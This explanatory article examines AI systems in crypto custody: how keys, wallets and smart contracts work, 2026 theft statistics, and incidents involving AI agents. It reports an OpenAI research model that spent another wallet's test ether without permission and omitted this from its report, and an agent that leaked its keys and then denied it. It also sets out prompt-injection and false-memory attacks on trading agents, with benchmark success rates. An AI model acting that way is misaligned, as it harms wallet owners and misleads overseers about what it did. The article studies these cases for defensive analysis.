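# Can AI be trusted with the custody and security of crypto assets?

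## What does holding crypto assets securely involve, and what is AI used for?

Crypto assets, such as bitcoin, ether and tokens tied to the dollar, are units of value recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers copy and update by common rules. Anyone who can produce the right digital signature can transfer them, so keeping them safe largely means controlling who or what can sign. Language models now propose and make payments, machine-learning systems screen withdrawals for signs of theft, and AI tools review the code that guards the assets. The engineers who run large wallets also use AI in their everyday work, which matters for security too.

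### Keys, wallets and contracts

An owner's control rests on a private key, a secret number that authorises spending from one address on the ledger. Software combines the key with the details of a payment to compute a signature, which any computer on the network can check without learning the key. If someone later alters the amount or the recipient, the signature becomes invalid. Most wallets compute all their keys from a seed phrase, a list of 12 or 24 words that the owner writes down as a backup. Anyone who learns or guesses the phrase can take the money, though guessing is infeasible if the words are random enough. In the summer of 2026, users learned that Coldcard, a hardware wallet for bitcoin, had sometimes generated phrases that were not random enough. Attackers could generate likely phrases on their own computers and check which ones opened real wallets, without touching a device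 (Fortune, 2026).

Custody means control over the keys, or over the system that signs with them. An exchange holds the keys itself, so its customers do not have custody, and their balances are a claim on the company.

The network can check that a signature is valid but not that the owner intended it, so a theft signed with the right key looks like any other payment. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of how AI systems connect to these networks, describes signing authority as a bearer asset, meaning that possession alone gives control, whereas a company can revoke an ordinary software credential. No one can reverse a finalised transaction without breaking the rules by which the network agrees on its ledger. Fortune (2025) noted that this irreversibility is one reason thieves increasingly target exchanges and individual holders.

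Stolen crypto can sometimes be frozen or recovered. Companies that issue dollar tokens can freeze them, and two of these, Tether and Circle, were among the partners that helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day of the theft from the exchange Binance in late October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses* reports that after a $120 million theft from Tectonic, a lending service on the Cronos blockchain, the operators of that network's computers rewound 114 minutes of its history and undid about $111 million of the theft. It also reports that people who called themselves ethical hackers returned $272 million to Liquid Network, a bitcoin-based system. Such recoveries require either someone with unusual power over the asset or goodwill from whoever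 took it, and a holder of plain bitcoin can't count on either.

Exchanges keep part of their funds in hot wallets, whose signing systems connect to the internet to process customers' withdrawals, as The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) explains. A cold wallet is safer because it keeps its keys offline, but the exchange Bybit lost $1.5 billion in February 2025 from what Khaleej Times' *Binance hack 2026* (2026) lists as a cold wallet. An offline key still has to sign transactions, which usually come from a computer connected to the internet.

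Owners can also divide the authority to sign transactions. A multisig wallet requires signatures from several keys, such as three out of five. An MPC (multi-party computation) wallet splits one key into shares that are used together to sign without ever being combined. Both arrangements can fail if their settings or software are weak. StablR, which issues dollar and euro tokens, required only one of three keys to create new tokens, and lost $2.8 million when attackers obtained a key. THORChain, a trading network that signs with key shares, lost $10.7 million because key material leaked gradually. Both cases come from the *Q2 2026 Security and Compliance Report* by Hacken, a firm that audits crypto projects.

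Many assets are kept in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move assets by their own rules. Lending, trading and similar services run by these programs are called decentralised finance, or DeFi. If a contract's rules have a flaw, a thief can rob it without stealing a key, by making a transaction that the rules allow. Rhea Finance lost $18.4 million this way, when an attacker used circular trading routes to get around a check on what each trade should return. The usual defence is an audit, a review of one code base meant to find all its serious bugs before anyone uses it. But contracts can stay in use long after their audit without being checked again. Hacken traced a loss of about $2.1 million at Thetanuts to an old vault whose logic nobody had reviewed since the original audit.

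Contracts often depend on an oracle, a data feed that supplies information such as an asset's price. In the $285 million theft from Drift Protocol, a DeFi service on the Solana blockchain, attackers used a false oracle price and took control of a multisig. They spent about six months deceiving members of the council that held the keys, and obtained signed approvals they could submit at any time. They then created a fake token, used it to inflate an oracle's price, and emptied the vaults in roughly twelve minutes on 1 April 2026. The multisig had no timelock (an enforced delay between approval and effect), so the team had no time to stop the theft. Hacken judged that a conventional code audit would not have caught the weakness.

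### The path of a payment

Suppose a company owes a supplier 50,000 dollar tokens. First, someone decides to pay, based on an invoice and an address. An outsider can forge the invoice, or pose as the supplier and announce a new address. If an AI agent (a language model that can act through tools, here including a wallet) makes the decision, the outsider can also use prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent treats as an instruction.

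Software then builds the transaction, turning "pay the supplier" into a recipient, an amount and, where a smart contract is involved, the function to call. Whoever controls that software controls what the signers are asked to approve. At Bybit, the tampered code in the wallet's web interface checked whether the user was one of the exchange's authorised signers and behaved normally for everyone else. The security consultancy NCC Group showed line by line that, for an authorised signer, the code saved the original transaction, substituted an operation that let an outside program act with the wallet's authority, sent this for signature, and then restored the original details.

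The next step is a simulation, which runs the transaction against a copy of the current ledger and lists the balances that would change. The result can be wrong if the simulation runs on the same compromised software that built the transaction, if a server gives it false ledger data, or if the ledger changes before the real transaction arrives. False ledger data can also cause large losses outside simulations. KelpDAO, a DeFi service, relied on a single verifier to confirm that tokens arriving from another blockchain were backed by assets. Attackers corrupted the data reaching that verifier, obtained about 116,500 unbacked tokens, and borrowed real assets against them, causing a loss of $292 million.

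A person, a group of key holders or an AI agent now authorises the payment. The signer can in principle check that the transaction matches the intention, but the signing device may display only a string of code. Approving a transaction without being able to read its real effect is called blind signing. Even a readable address helps only if the signer has a trustworthy copy to compare it with. Tampering with the destination address of a multisig payment cost the project SUPERFORTUNE $5.66 million in the second quarter of 2026.

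The signing service, the software or hardware that applies the key on request, handles the next step. It can verify who is asking and enforce a signing policy, meaning limits on payments that apply regardless of what the requester wants. It cannot distinguish an honest request from a dishonest one made with an engineer's stolen credentials, so a thief does not need to learn the key. The National reported that Binance found no evidence that its private keys had leaked, although the attackers had reached the system that signs with them.

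Finally, the network executes the transaction. A plain transfer to a supplier faces few new risks at this step, but a trade is more exposed because pending transactions are often public. Algithami describes how others place orders just before and after a large trade to profit at the trader's expense. If the transaction calls a contract that relies on an oracle, anyone who can distort the oracle's data can also distort the result.

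### Where AI enters

AI agents can handle the steps of a crypto transaction from the decision to the signature. Algithami's classification ranges from systems that only read the ledger, through those that simulate transactions and propose them for a person to approve, to delegated execution and fully autonomous signing. It also includes groups of cooperating agents. Products at the autonomous end are already on sale to ordinary users. The Trust Wallet Agent Kit, launched in March 2026, lets agents carry out real transactions on more than 25 blockchains under rules that the user sets, according to OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026). In August, Binance launched Agent OS, which lets models such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. Agent OS has no built-in loss limit, and OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to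 Trade* (2026) notes that customers must contain the risk themselves by capping a subaccount.

A monitor checks payments and flags or stops suspicious ones, ideally before they are signed. Binance describes machine-learning systems that halt outgoing transfers when an account's behaviour becomes abnormal.

AI is also used to review the code of a wallet or contract before any payment depends on it. Coinkite, the Canadian maker of the Coldcard wallet, used AI tools to review the device's firmware. The tools missed the flaw that made seed phrases guessable, and attackers took more than $100 million in bitcoin, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). In another case, a language model helped researchers find a four-year-old bug in Orchard, a component of the privacy-oriented currency Zcash.

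The last and least visible use is by staff who maintain wallets, who write code with assistants such as GitHub Copilot and look things up with internal AI tools. These tools have no formal role in payments, but they run on computers that hold passwords and permissions. The Binance attackers used one of the company's internal AI tools on their way to the signing service, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

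Recall and precision measure how well a monitor or reviewer works. Recall is the share of real problems that it finds, and precision is the share of its reported problems that are real. The two can differ widely when real problems are rare. If a monitor checks a million payments, of which 100 are thefts, and catches 90 of the thefts while wrongly flagging one honest payment in a thousand, its recall is 90 per cent. But it also flags about 1,000 honest payments, so its precision is only about 8 per cent, and a team that must check every alarm will spend most of its time on honest customers. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more thefts through.

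Companies seldom publish the figures needed to calculate precision or recall. Binance reports that it blocked $6.69 billion in attempted fraud and scams against 5.4 million users in its 2025 financial year. Calculating recall would also require data on the thefts its system missed, and calculating precision would require data on the legitimate payments it held up. Errors have different consequences in code review, where a false alarm wastes some hours of a developer's time but a missed bug can leave money at risk for years.

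### How much thieves took in 2026

Totals for incidents and losses vary by source. TRM Labs, a company that traces funds on blockchains, recorded 207 incidents and about $972 million in losses in the first half of 2026. Its count covers hacks and exploits but excludes phishing, scams and other fraud. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* reports fewer incidents, 83, but larger losses, $2.3 billion, for the same period a year earlier. Hacken counted $1.18 billion in losses across 107 incidents in the third quarter. That total includes $387 million that victims later got back or networks reversed, and a further $410 million that the operators of the robbed services covered from their own resources.

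One cannot simply add the two series together. Hacken's totals for the first two quarters come to about $1.25 billion, some $275 million more than TRM's. Hacken's first quarter includes a $282 million phishing theft from an individual, which TRM's rule would seem to exclude. That theft alone would be enough to explain the gap. However, TRM counted more incidents in the second quarter, 123 to Hacken's 67.

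Both firms nevertheless find the same split between flaws in contracts and failures elsewhere.

| Count | Period in 2026 | Incidents | Total loss | Contract exploits | Main source of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | January–June | 207 | $972 million | 125 incidents | Infrastructure and operations, including stolen keys: 76% |
| Hacken | April–June | 67 | $764 million | 44 incidents, $88 million | Access control and operations: 88% |
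| Hacken, via iProUP | July–September | 107 | $1.18 billion | 71 incidents, $228 million | Suppliers, development tools and uninstalled fixes: 77% |

Contract exploits are frequent and mostly small. The median hack in TRM's data cost about $219,000, but the mean was $4.7 million because a few thefts through keys, staff or infrastructure total more than all the others. Losses were similarly concentrated in November, when the security firm CertiK attributed $207.6 million of $268.2 million to eleven wallet breaches (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*).

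Bugs outside smart contracts also cause large losses. In the largest theft of the third quarter, attackers took $387 million from the exchange Bitget through a vulnerability in a security product that Bitget had bought from another company. The Coldcard loss, which Hacken puts at $115 million, began with an error in firmware from 2021. An audit of smart contracts would not have covered either piece of software.

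The theft from Binance on 29 October was nearly three times TRM's half-year total and Hacken's quarterly total combined. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* puts the theft at $6.36 billion across ten blockchains and points to a failure in the hot-wallet signing infrastructure. The investment firm ARK Invest counted $8.7 billion in losses for the year by November, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Has Lost 57 Cents to Hackers for Every Dollar Earned*, and the Binance theft accounted for almost three quarters of that.

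## How can outsiders make an AI agent pay them?

An outsider can take money from an AI agent's wallet without the private key by getting the agent to request the payment. The usual method is prompt injection, which can cost very little. In May 2026, a thief used a post in Morse code to take at least $150,000 in tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

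### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model reads a single sequence of text and computes a likely continuation. In an agent, that sequence starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The user's request comes next, along with whatever the agent has fetched while working, such as web pages, emails, tool outputs and notes from earlier sessions. Labels mark where each part came from, and developers train models to obey some parts and treat the others only as information. Training makes this behaviour likely but does not enforce it. A database, by contrast, can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so that nothing typed in the name field runs as a command.

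*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by where the hostile text enters the agent's context, the information the agent acts on. The context consists of what users type, data from outside, fixed background knowledge and the stored history of earlier interactions. Given this context, the model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions, and the agent carries out the most probable one. The attacker adds a limited amount of text to one part of the context, chosen to make a payment to the attacker the most probable action.

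In direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent as a user, so the text enters through *p*. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text in something the agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or a social media reply, so it enters through *d*. Memory injection puts the text into *h*, where it can take effect days later in a conversation with a different person. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) still lists confusing data with instructions as a weakness of current models, and reports that indirect injection is increasing.

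The Freysa contest of November 2024 invited the public to try direct injection on an AI agent. The organisers gave the agent control of a pot of money and forbade it, in its system prompt, to release any. This prohibition existed only as text in the model's context, so other text could outweigh it. Entrants paid a rising fee for each message to the agent, and most of the fees went into the pot. The first 481 messages failed. The 482nd claimed to open a new session, told the agent that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, and offered to contribute $100. The agent called the function and paid out about $47,000.

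### The theft from Grok's wallet

Bankr is a trading service that carries out orders written in plain language, including orders that people post on X. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reports that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, Bankrbot, and that Grok's account got one this way. The wallet held 3 billion DRB tokens. According to Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA*, Bankrbot had created DRB after it treated a post as an order to launch a token.

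It is hard to say who controlled this wallet. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said it was controlled by whoever controls the X account, not by staff at Bankr or xAI. An AI-agent specialist whom Cryptoast identifies as Vadim said the controller was Bankr, which executed whatever appeared in Grok's feed. Rivera Campos (2026) gives the most practical description in *How Grok got prompt-injected*: anyone who could influence what Grok posted effectively controlled the money.

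The thief first needed the wallet to have wide permissions. Bankr gives extra transfer rights to wallets that hold a Bankr Club Membership, a token that works as a pass. Grok's wallet held one by 4 May 2026, but accounts differ on how it got there. Rivera Campos writes that the attacker sent it as the first step of the theft, while CryptoSlate reports that the attacker identified a pass already in the wallet. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* quotes a statement from Bankrbot blaming a "gifted" membership, which fits Rivera Campos's account better, though the statement does not say who gave it.

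The attacker then posted Morse code to Grok on X and asked for a translation. Grok published the decoded message, which included the tag @bankrbot and an order to send 3 billion DRB to a particular address. The attacker's post has since disappeared, and CryptoSlate could not examine it, so its exact wording is uncertain, as is a report that it contained further formatting tricks.

Bankrbot monitors X for orders, and it had now received a well-formed order from an account with a wallet and a membership. Within seconds it signed the transfer and broadcast it on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, according to Zealynx's *Indirect prompt injection* (2026).

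0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored every reply from Grok, to stop one language model from passing injected text to another. The developers left out this block when they rewrote the agent. After the theft, they added a stronger one and reminded owners of an existing setting that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X.

Rivera Campos puts the loss at $150,000 to $174,000, CryptoSlate at $155,000 to $200,000, and Cryptoast at about $210,000. Some variation is expected because the token was small and its price collapsed right after the theft. The thief returned about 80 per cent of the funds, but only after DRB holders had worked out the thief's real identity, according to Rivera Campos. 0xDeployer left the decision on the other 20 per cent to a discussion with the token's community.

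Neither program obviously malfunctioned. Grok translated a message for a stranger, as public chatbots ordinarily do, and Bankrbot executed an order from an account that its rules allowed to give orders. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* classes the theft as a confused-deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a program to use its own authority on the outsider's behalf. Bankrbot verified which account had posted the text, but not whether the text originally came from someone entitled to spend the money. Probably no such person existed, since the account belonged to a chatbot that publicly answers strangers' questions.

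### The breach of 19 May

Fifteen days later, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. Bankr halted swaps, transfers and token launches, and promised to reimburse all losses, as Bitcoinist (2026) reports. It did not give a cause in the announcement.

Yu Xian, a founder of the security firm SlowMist, said the breach happened because trust between Grok and Bankrbot let the attacker push through unauthorised signatures. Many reports repeated this explanation. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) reproduces Yu Xian's post, which credits the explanation to a reply from Bankrbot. A language model's explanation of its own security failure is weak evidence, since Bankrbot could have been repeating what people had written about the theft of 4 May.

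Other evidence points towards stolen keys. The entrepreneur Austen Allred, who lost ether from one of the wallets, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones with a new seed phrase on a clean device, and check their computers and phones for malware. This advice makes sense if an attacker may have the keys, but it would do little against someone who posts misleading messages to a bot. The method used on 4 May also doesn't obviously explain this case. It made Grok's account issue an order for Grok's own wallet, whereas this attacker reached 14 wallets, at least some of which belonged to other people.

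The size of the loss is also unclear. The Merkle puts it at $170,000 or more, but its account describes Morse-code messages and seems to merge the two incidents. According to Bitcoinist, some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and three addresses that Yu Xian linked to the attacker held a total of $440,000. The security firm Blockaid has since called "Bankr's $216,000 exploit" the first AI-related exploit, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026), but that figure could refer to either event. The 4 May theft is a well-documented case of prompt injection, but the 19 May breach should not count as a second one without better evidence.

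### Planting a false memory

Patlan and colleagues ran their own attacks on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade crypto and post on social networks. At the time of their paper, bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the language model by storing them in a plugin, a separate software module. The model controls only when the plugin is called. In the researchers' tests, this stopped secrets from leaking, but the model still controlled whether a payment was made.

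Researchers connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and to a wallet on one of Ethereum's test networks, whose coins have no value. They replied to the agent on X and asked it to transfer 0.001 ether to "my other account", and it did. When they repeated the request on the main Ethereum network, the agent sent real money.

The researchers stopped this attack by enclosing all text from X in tags that marked it as data and using the system prompt to tell the model not to follow instructions found there. But this defence failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. ElizaOS stores its whole conversation history in one database and feeds parts of it back to the model, so the malicious request followed a record of a similar, legitimate one. None of the prompt-based defences on X blocked the attack in that case.

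In a more ambitious attack based on that result, the researchers wrote the misleading history themselves. On the chat service Discord, they sent the agent a message containing an invented exchange, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, followed by an innocent question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the entire message. Later, when a user on X asked the agent to send ether, it retrieved the invented exchange along with the real history and sent the money to the attacker's address. The user's request was legitimate, and the attacker had never written to the agent on X.

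An attacker who can write to the agent's database doesn't need to send a Discord message. In a test with an ElizaOS plugin for the Cosmos blockchains, the researchers inserted a line into the database that told the agent to replace the recipient's address in all future token transfers. When a user then requested a transfer to a specific address, the agent sent the test tokens to a different one. Breaking into a database is harder than posting a message, but many ElizaOS bots keep their databases with online storage services.

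### How often the attacks succeeded

To measure these weaknesses, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks on them. One group of tasks covers basic operations such as transfers and staking (locking up tokens to earn a reward), another covers trading, and the third covers voting and NFTs (tokens that represent unique items). A typical trading task is to check the price of ether and place an order that follows the recent trend. In the matching attack, the attacker tells the agent to buy a token called PHISH instead, "due to user security policy". An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

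The researchers ran each attack twice, once as an indirect injection through a tool's output and once as a planted memory. The core text was the same, but they gave the indirect version an advantage by wrapping it in a message that used the names of both the user and the model, which had worked best in earlier research. The memory had only a neutral introduction. They also tried three system prompts. The basic one contained no special warnings, the second described the danger of risky instructions at length, and the third required the user's explicit confirmation before any transaction. With all three, delimiters marked retrieved text as data.

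The table combines the three groups of tasks, weighted by the number of attacks in each.

| Model | Indirect, basic prompt | Indirect, warning | Indirect, confirmation | Memory, basic prompt | Memory, warning | Memory, confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 58% | 18% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 29% | 5% | 95% | 77% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% | 13% | 78% | 64% | 46% |
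| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 75% | 51% | 40% |

Warnings made indirect injection much less successful against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but made almost no difference for the smallest model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted indirect injection even with the basic prompt, but planted memories succeeded against it in 55 per cent of attempts across the three prompts. The wording of the planted text mattered a good deal. Under the confirmation rule, planted memories succeeded 18 per cent of the time for basic operations, where the text was blunt, and 60 per cent of the time for voting and NFTs, where the researchers had written their most manipulative texts.

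The confirmation columns overstate the benefit of the confirmation rule, because part of the fall in successful attacks came from agents doing less overall. With no attack, GPT-4o completed 122 of the 135 tasks with the basic prompt but only 25 with the confirmation rule, most likely because it stopped to ask in an automated test where nobody could answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 remained more useful, completing 101 tasks with the rule and 126 with the basic prompt.

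The memory figures may also overstate the danger. They apply only once the attacker has got the text into the agent's memory, which would be much harder if the agent kept a separate, protected history for each user. And in a sample run that the researchers published, the retrieved memory reached the model labelled as a message from the user, whose instructions the model is meant to follow. An agent that labelled its memories differently might resist the attack better.

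Further training helped far more than any system prompt. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 ordinary tasks, then tested it with 121 memory attacks on 31 single-step tasks. The attacks' success rate fell from 85.1 per cent to 1.7 per cent, and the model completed slightly more of the legitimate tasks than before. The result is impressive, but the test was narrow, because the attacks were of the same general kind as those in the training data and no attacker had a chance to study the trained model and adjust.

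### What better models fix

The success rate of indirect injection with the basic prompt fell from 75 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 2 per cent with its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so better models can fix a good part of this problem. The table describes agents of early 2025, and by December 2026 developers had replaced all four of its models several times. Newer models probably resist crude injections at least as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. It is less clear how well they resist planted memories, where the same change of model reduced the success rate only from 78 to 75 per cent.

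Even a low success rate per attempt can be too high if anyone can message the agent that controls a wallet. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that rejects one wording will tend to reject similar ones. But attackers learn from their failures, as the Freysa contestants did, whereas CrAIBench used fixed texts. Replying on X is free, so a single success may make thousands of failed attempts worthwhile.

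Much of the fault for the theft of 4 May lay outside the models. Grok could perhaps have refused to publish a decoded payment order, but the wallet's safety would then have depended on a general-purpose chatbot recognising every such order, in any code or language. A more capable model inside Bankrbot might have found the post odd, but the order was valid under Bankr's rules. Vadim concluded that smarter models are the wrong remedy and that developers should stop building systems that treat a model's text as authorisation to move money.

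Patlan and colleagues put more hope in training the models. They acknowledge that an allowlist of approved addresses would limit theft, but object that it would burden anyone who often pays new recipients, and that asking a person to confirm each payment defeats the purpose of automation. They would rather train models to understand that they are handling someone else's money, as a professional auditor does, and combine this with memory systems that check and isolate what they store. Their result with Qwen gives this idea some support. But it doesn't fit the Bankr theft well, because training can't teach a model who is entitled to spend from a wallet if the service that runs the wallet has never decided this.

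Some attacks give an agent false information rather than instructions it could resist. Patlan and colleagues describe how an attacker could run many fake accounts on X or Discord that praise a worthless token. An agent that trades on public sentiment would then buy the token from the attacker at an inflated price. A forged invoice could similarly deceive an agent that pays suppliers. A better model may notice that the payment address differs from last month's, but only if its record of last month's payment is genuine.

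## What goes wrong when nobody attacks the agent?

AI agents also lose or misuse money when no outsider is trying to mislead them. In February 2026, one agent published the keys to its own wallet, and another gave a stranger its entire stock of a token. In June, an OpenAI research model spent test coins from a wallet it had no permission to use. These failures have different causes. A leaked key lets anyone spend, whatever the agent does next. A mistaken payment can come from an agent doing its job with wrong information. The OpenAI model had the relevant facts and went ahead after the question of permission had come up in its reasoning.

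### A key in the model's context

An agent called Owockibot published its keys while denying that it had done so. Someone else took about $2,100 without having to trick the agent first.

A language model has no protected place for secrets. If a key enters its context, perhaps because a tool printed it or the agent opened a settings file, the model can reproduce it like any other text. Agents need this ability to repeat addresses and amounts correctly. An instruction never to reveal the key makes a leak less likely but can't rule it out. The agent may leak the key when it posts an error message, writes a progress report or saves its working files somewhere public. A filter that searches outgoing text for the exact key would miss one that the model had encoded or split across two messages.

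Owockibot's denial was poor evidence that the keys were safe. A model that is asked whether it has leaked a key produces a plausible answer from its current context. It checks its past posts only if it has a tool for that and uses it.

People who run agents leak secrets too. Moltbot, a personal assistant also known as Clawdbot, became hugely popular in January 2026. Its documentation advises users to treat its working folder as private and back it up to a private code repository, but some users backed it up to public ones. The security company GitGuardian found 181 different secrets in repositories named after the assistant, according to *moltbot personal assistant goes viral and so do your secrets*. The count has no separate figure for wallet keys.

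The owner of a leaked private key has to move the assets to a new key before someone else takes them, and may have very little time. Protos' *Mempool bots battle over compromised BTC* describes automated programs that watch bitcoin addresses whose keys are known or guessable. When a deposit arrives, the programs compete to withdraw it by offering ever higher fees. One hobbyist said the programs will give up 99.9 per cent of the money in fees to win. In November 2025, someone sent $70,000 to such an address. The owner of a newly leaked key may have a little longer, because somebody has to notice the leak first, but can't count on it.

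Keeping the key in separate software, as ElizaOS does, prevents this kind of leak but not a mistaken payment.

### A gift of 52 million tokens

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, created a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde on 19 February 2026. He gave it $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and the goal of turning this into $1 million. The bot controlled its own wallet and X account, according to *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026). It also held a large amount of LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token people trade mainly as a joke), and gave small sums to people who begged from it on X.

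Three days later, an X user asked for 4 SOL, about $350, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The bot sent 52,439,283 LOBSTAR, about 5 per cent of the total supply, then posted that it had meant to send four dollars. The story may well have been a joke or a lie, but the user had asked for far less than the bot sent, and Pash said the cause was not prompt injection.

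In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash describes finding that the bot had crashed and been inactive for more than six hours. The conversation contained a tool name of more than 200 characters, so the language model's interface rejected every request. Shortening the conversation didn't help, so Pash started a new session. SolanaFloor's *AI agent accidentally gifts entire 441k memecoin holdings* adds that the crash had also stopped the routine that saves important parts of a conversation. The restarted bot still had its long-term notes and the files that described its personality, but no record of its balance or of where its 52 million tokens had come from. It went back to buying tokens and sending them to people without accounting for the tokens it already held. If it bought a few dollars' worth and then sent whatever was in the wallet, it would have given away its existing tokens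 as well.

Pash's account, though it comes from the person responsible for the bot, explains the transfer better than a misplaced decimal point, which others suggested. A decimal error would mean that the bot intended to send 52,439 tokens, worth roughly 4 SOL, and sent a thousand times as many. But COIN360 reports that the transfer emptied the bot's whole LOBSTAR balance, and a decimal error would match that balance only by coincidence. The true balance was on the public ledger throughout. If the software had read it and given it to the model at the start of each session, the bot might have avoided this mistake.

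The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values them at $441,000. According to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*, they were worth about $250,000 when the bot sent them and rose to the higher figure only after the story had spread. The recipient sold them all in about 15 minutes for about $40,000.

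The gap is so wide because small tokens often trade against a pool of limited size. A common type of pool holds two assets and sets the price so that the product of the two balances stays constant. Suppose it holds *R* dollars' worth of the other asset, and someone sells tokens whose market value is *N*. Ignoring fees, the seller receives

*N* × *R* ÷ (*N* + *R*),

which is always less than *R*. With *N* at $250,000, a pool with an *R* of about $48,000 would pay about $40,000. The real sale took several minutes and may have used more than one pool, so these numbers are only an illustration.

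The bot could hardly have got much more by selling the tokens just as quickly, so $40,000 is a fairer estimate of the loss than $441,000. But the loss was that small only because of the tokens the wallet happened to hold. If the bot had given away $250,000 in dollar tokens, the recipient could have kept close to the full amount.

ITC.ua also quotes Pash advising people who build agents to give them desires and let them have fun, without guardrails or lists of forbidden actions. If an agent built this way controls a wallet with no other limits, one mistake can lose the entire balance.

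### Spending from someone else's wallet

Lobstar Wilde had permission to give money away but got the amount wrong. OpenAI's research model, from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, paid a reasonable amount from an account it had no right to use.

On 26 June 2026, the model received a coding task involving a prototype crypto trading app. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes the assignment, which included replacing placeholder contract addresses with working contracts on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. The model was allowed to deploy contracts if it couldn't find suitable ones. Deploying a contract on Sepolia requires a fee in test ether, which is worthless. But the model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any wallet it might find, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without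 authorization* (2026).

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model first tried to get free test tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it wrote a script that computed accounts from seed phrases developers commonly use for testing. Because these phrases are public, anyone can compute the same private keys. The script checked the balances of 362 addresses and found one with enough test ether to pay the fees.

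Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes parts of the model's written reasoning. The model wrote that the key was public and that the funds "could be stolen anytime", and concluded "We can deploy!" It then asked whether using the funds was ethical, and answered that they were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia's currency was worthless. The model used the account, completed the task and reported its success without mentioning whose account had paid.

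OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September, 91 days later, during an audit of earlier runs. According to The Block, the company concluded that a model might rely on its own estimate of the harm when it should get the owner's permission.

The model's judgement about harm had some basis, since the tokens had almost no value and a person who funds an account with a public seed phrase may not mind if others use it. A human developer in a hurry might have done the same. But apart from the tokens' low value, nothing in this reasoning is specific to a test network. The argument that funds are abandoned if their key is public would apply equally to real money, yet Coldcard users whose seed phrases turned out in the summer of 2026 to be guessable had not abandoned their bitcoin.

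An agent also rarely knows enough to judge the harm. The ledger shows an account's balance but not what its owner needs the money for, so the agent can't tell whether even a small withdrawal would make an important payment fail. The task can bias its judgement too, because the agent can keep working if it decides the spending is harmless. In this case, the model raised the ethical question only after concluding that it could deploy.

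The owner's consent determines whether a payment is allowed, without any such estimate. The owner may refuse a harmless payment or accept a risky one, and bears the loss either way. Consent is also easier to enforce, because a signing service can check whether a payment is within the owner's limits but can't reliably check whether it is harmless. The model didn't have permission, and it could easily have stopped and reported that it had no money for the fee.

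Forgetting instructions is one possible cause of such behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and that training them to remember better had helped. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain this case, since The Block reports that the model considered whether it had permission to use the funds. It wrongly concluded that it did.

The model made matters worse by leaving the payment out of its report, which misled whoever had set the task and gave them no reason to look for a problem. It may not have meant to conceal anything. Tom's Hardware suggests that the model may have omitted the payment because it had already justified it.

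OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in similar tests, and its monitoring now alerts security staff if a model gets online without permission. An agent that makes real payments can't be cut off this way, because it needs a connection. On the main Ethereum network, searching well-known seed phrases would probably turn up little, since thieves can search them too. But an agent working inside a company might find a colleague's key in a shared file, and the same reasoning could lead it to use the key.

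### How often agents break the rules

By mid-October, OpenAI's public tracker listed 19 cases in which its models had gone against instructions or safety rules, according to Grigera Naón. The list doesn't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

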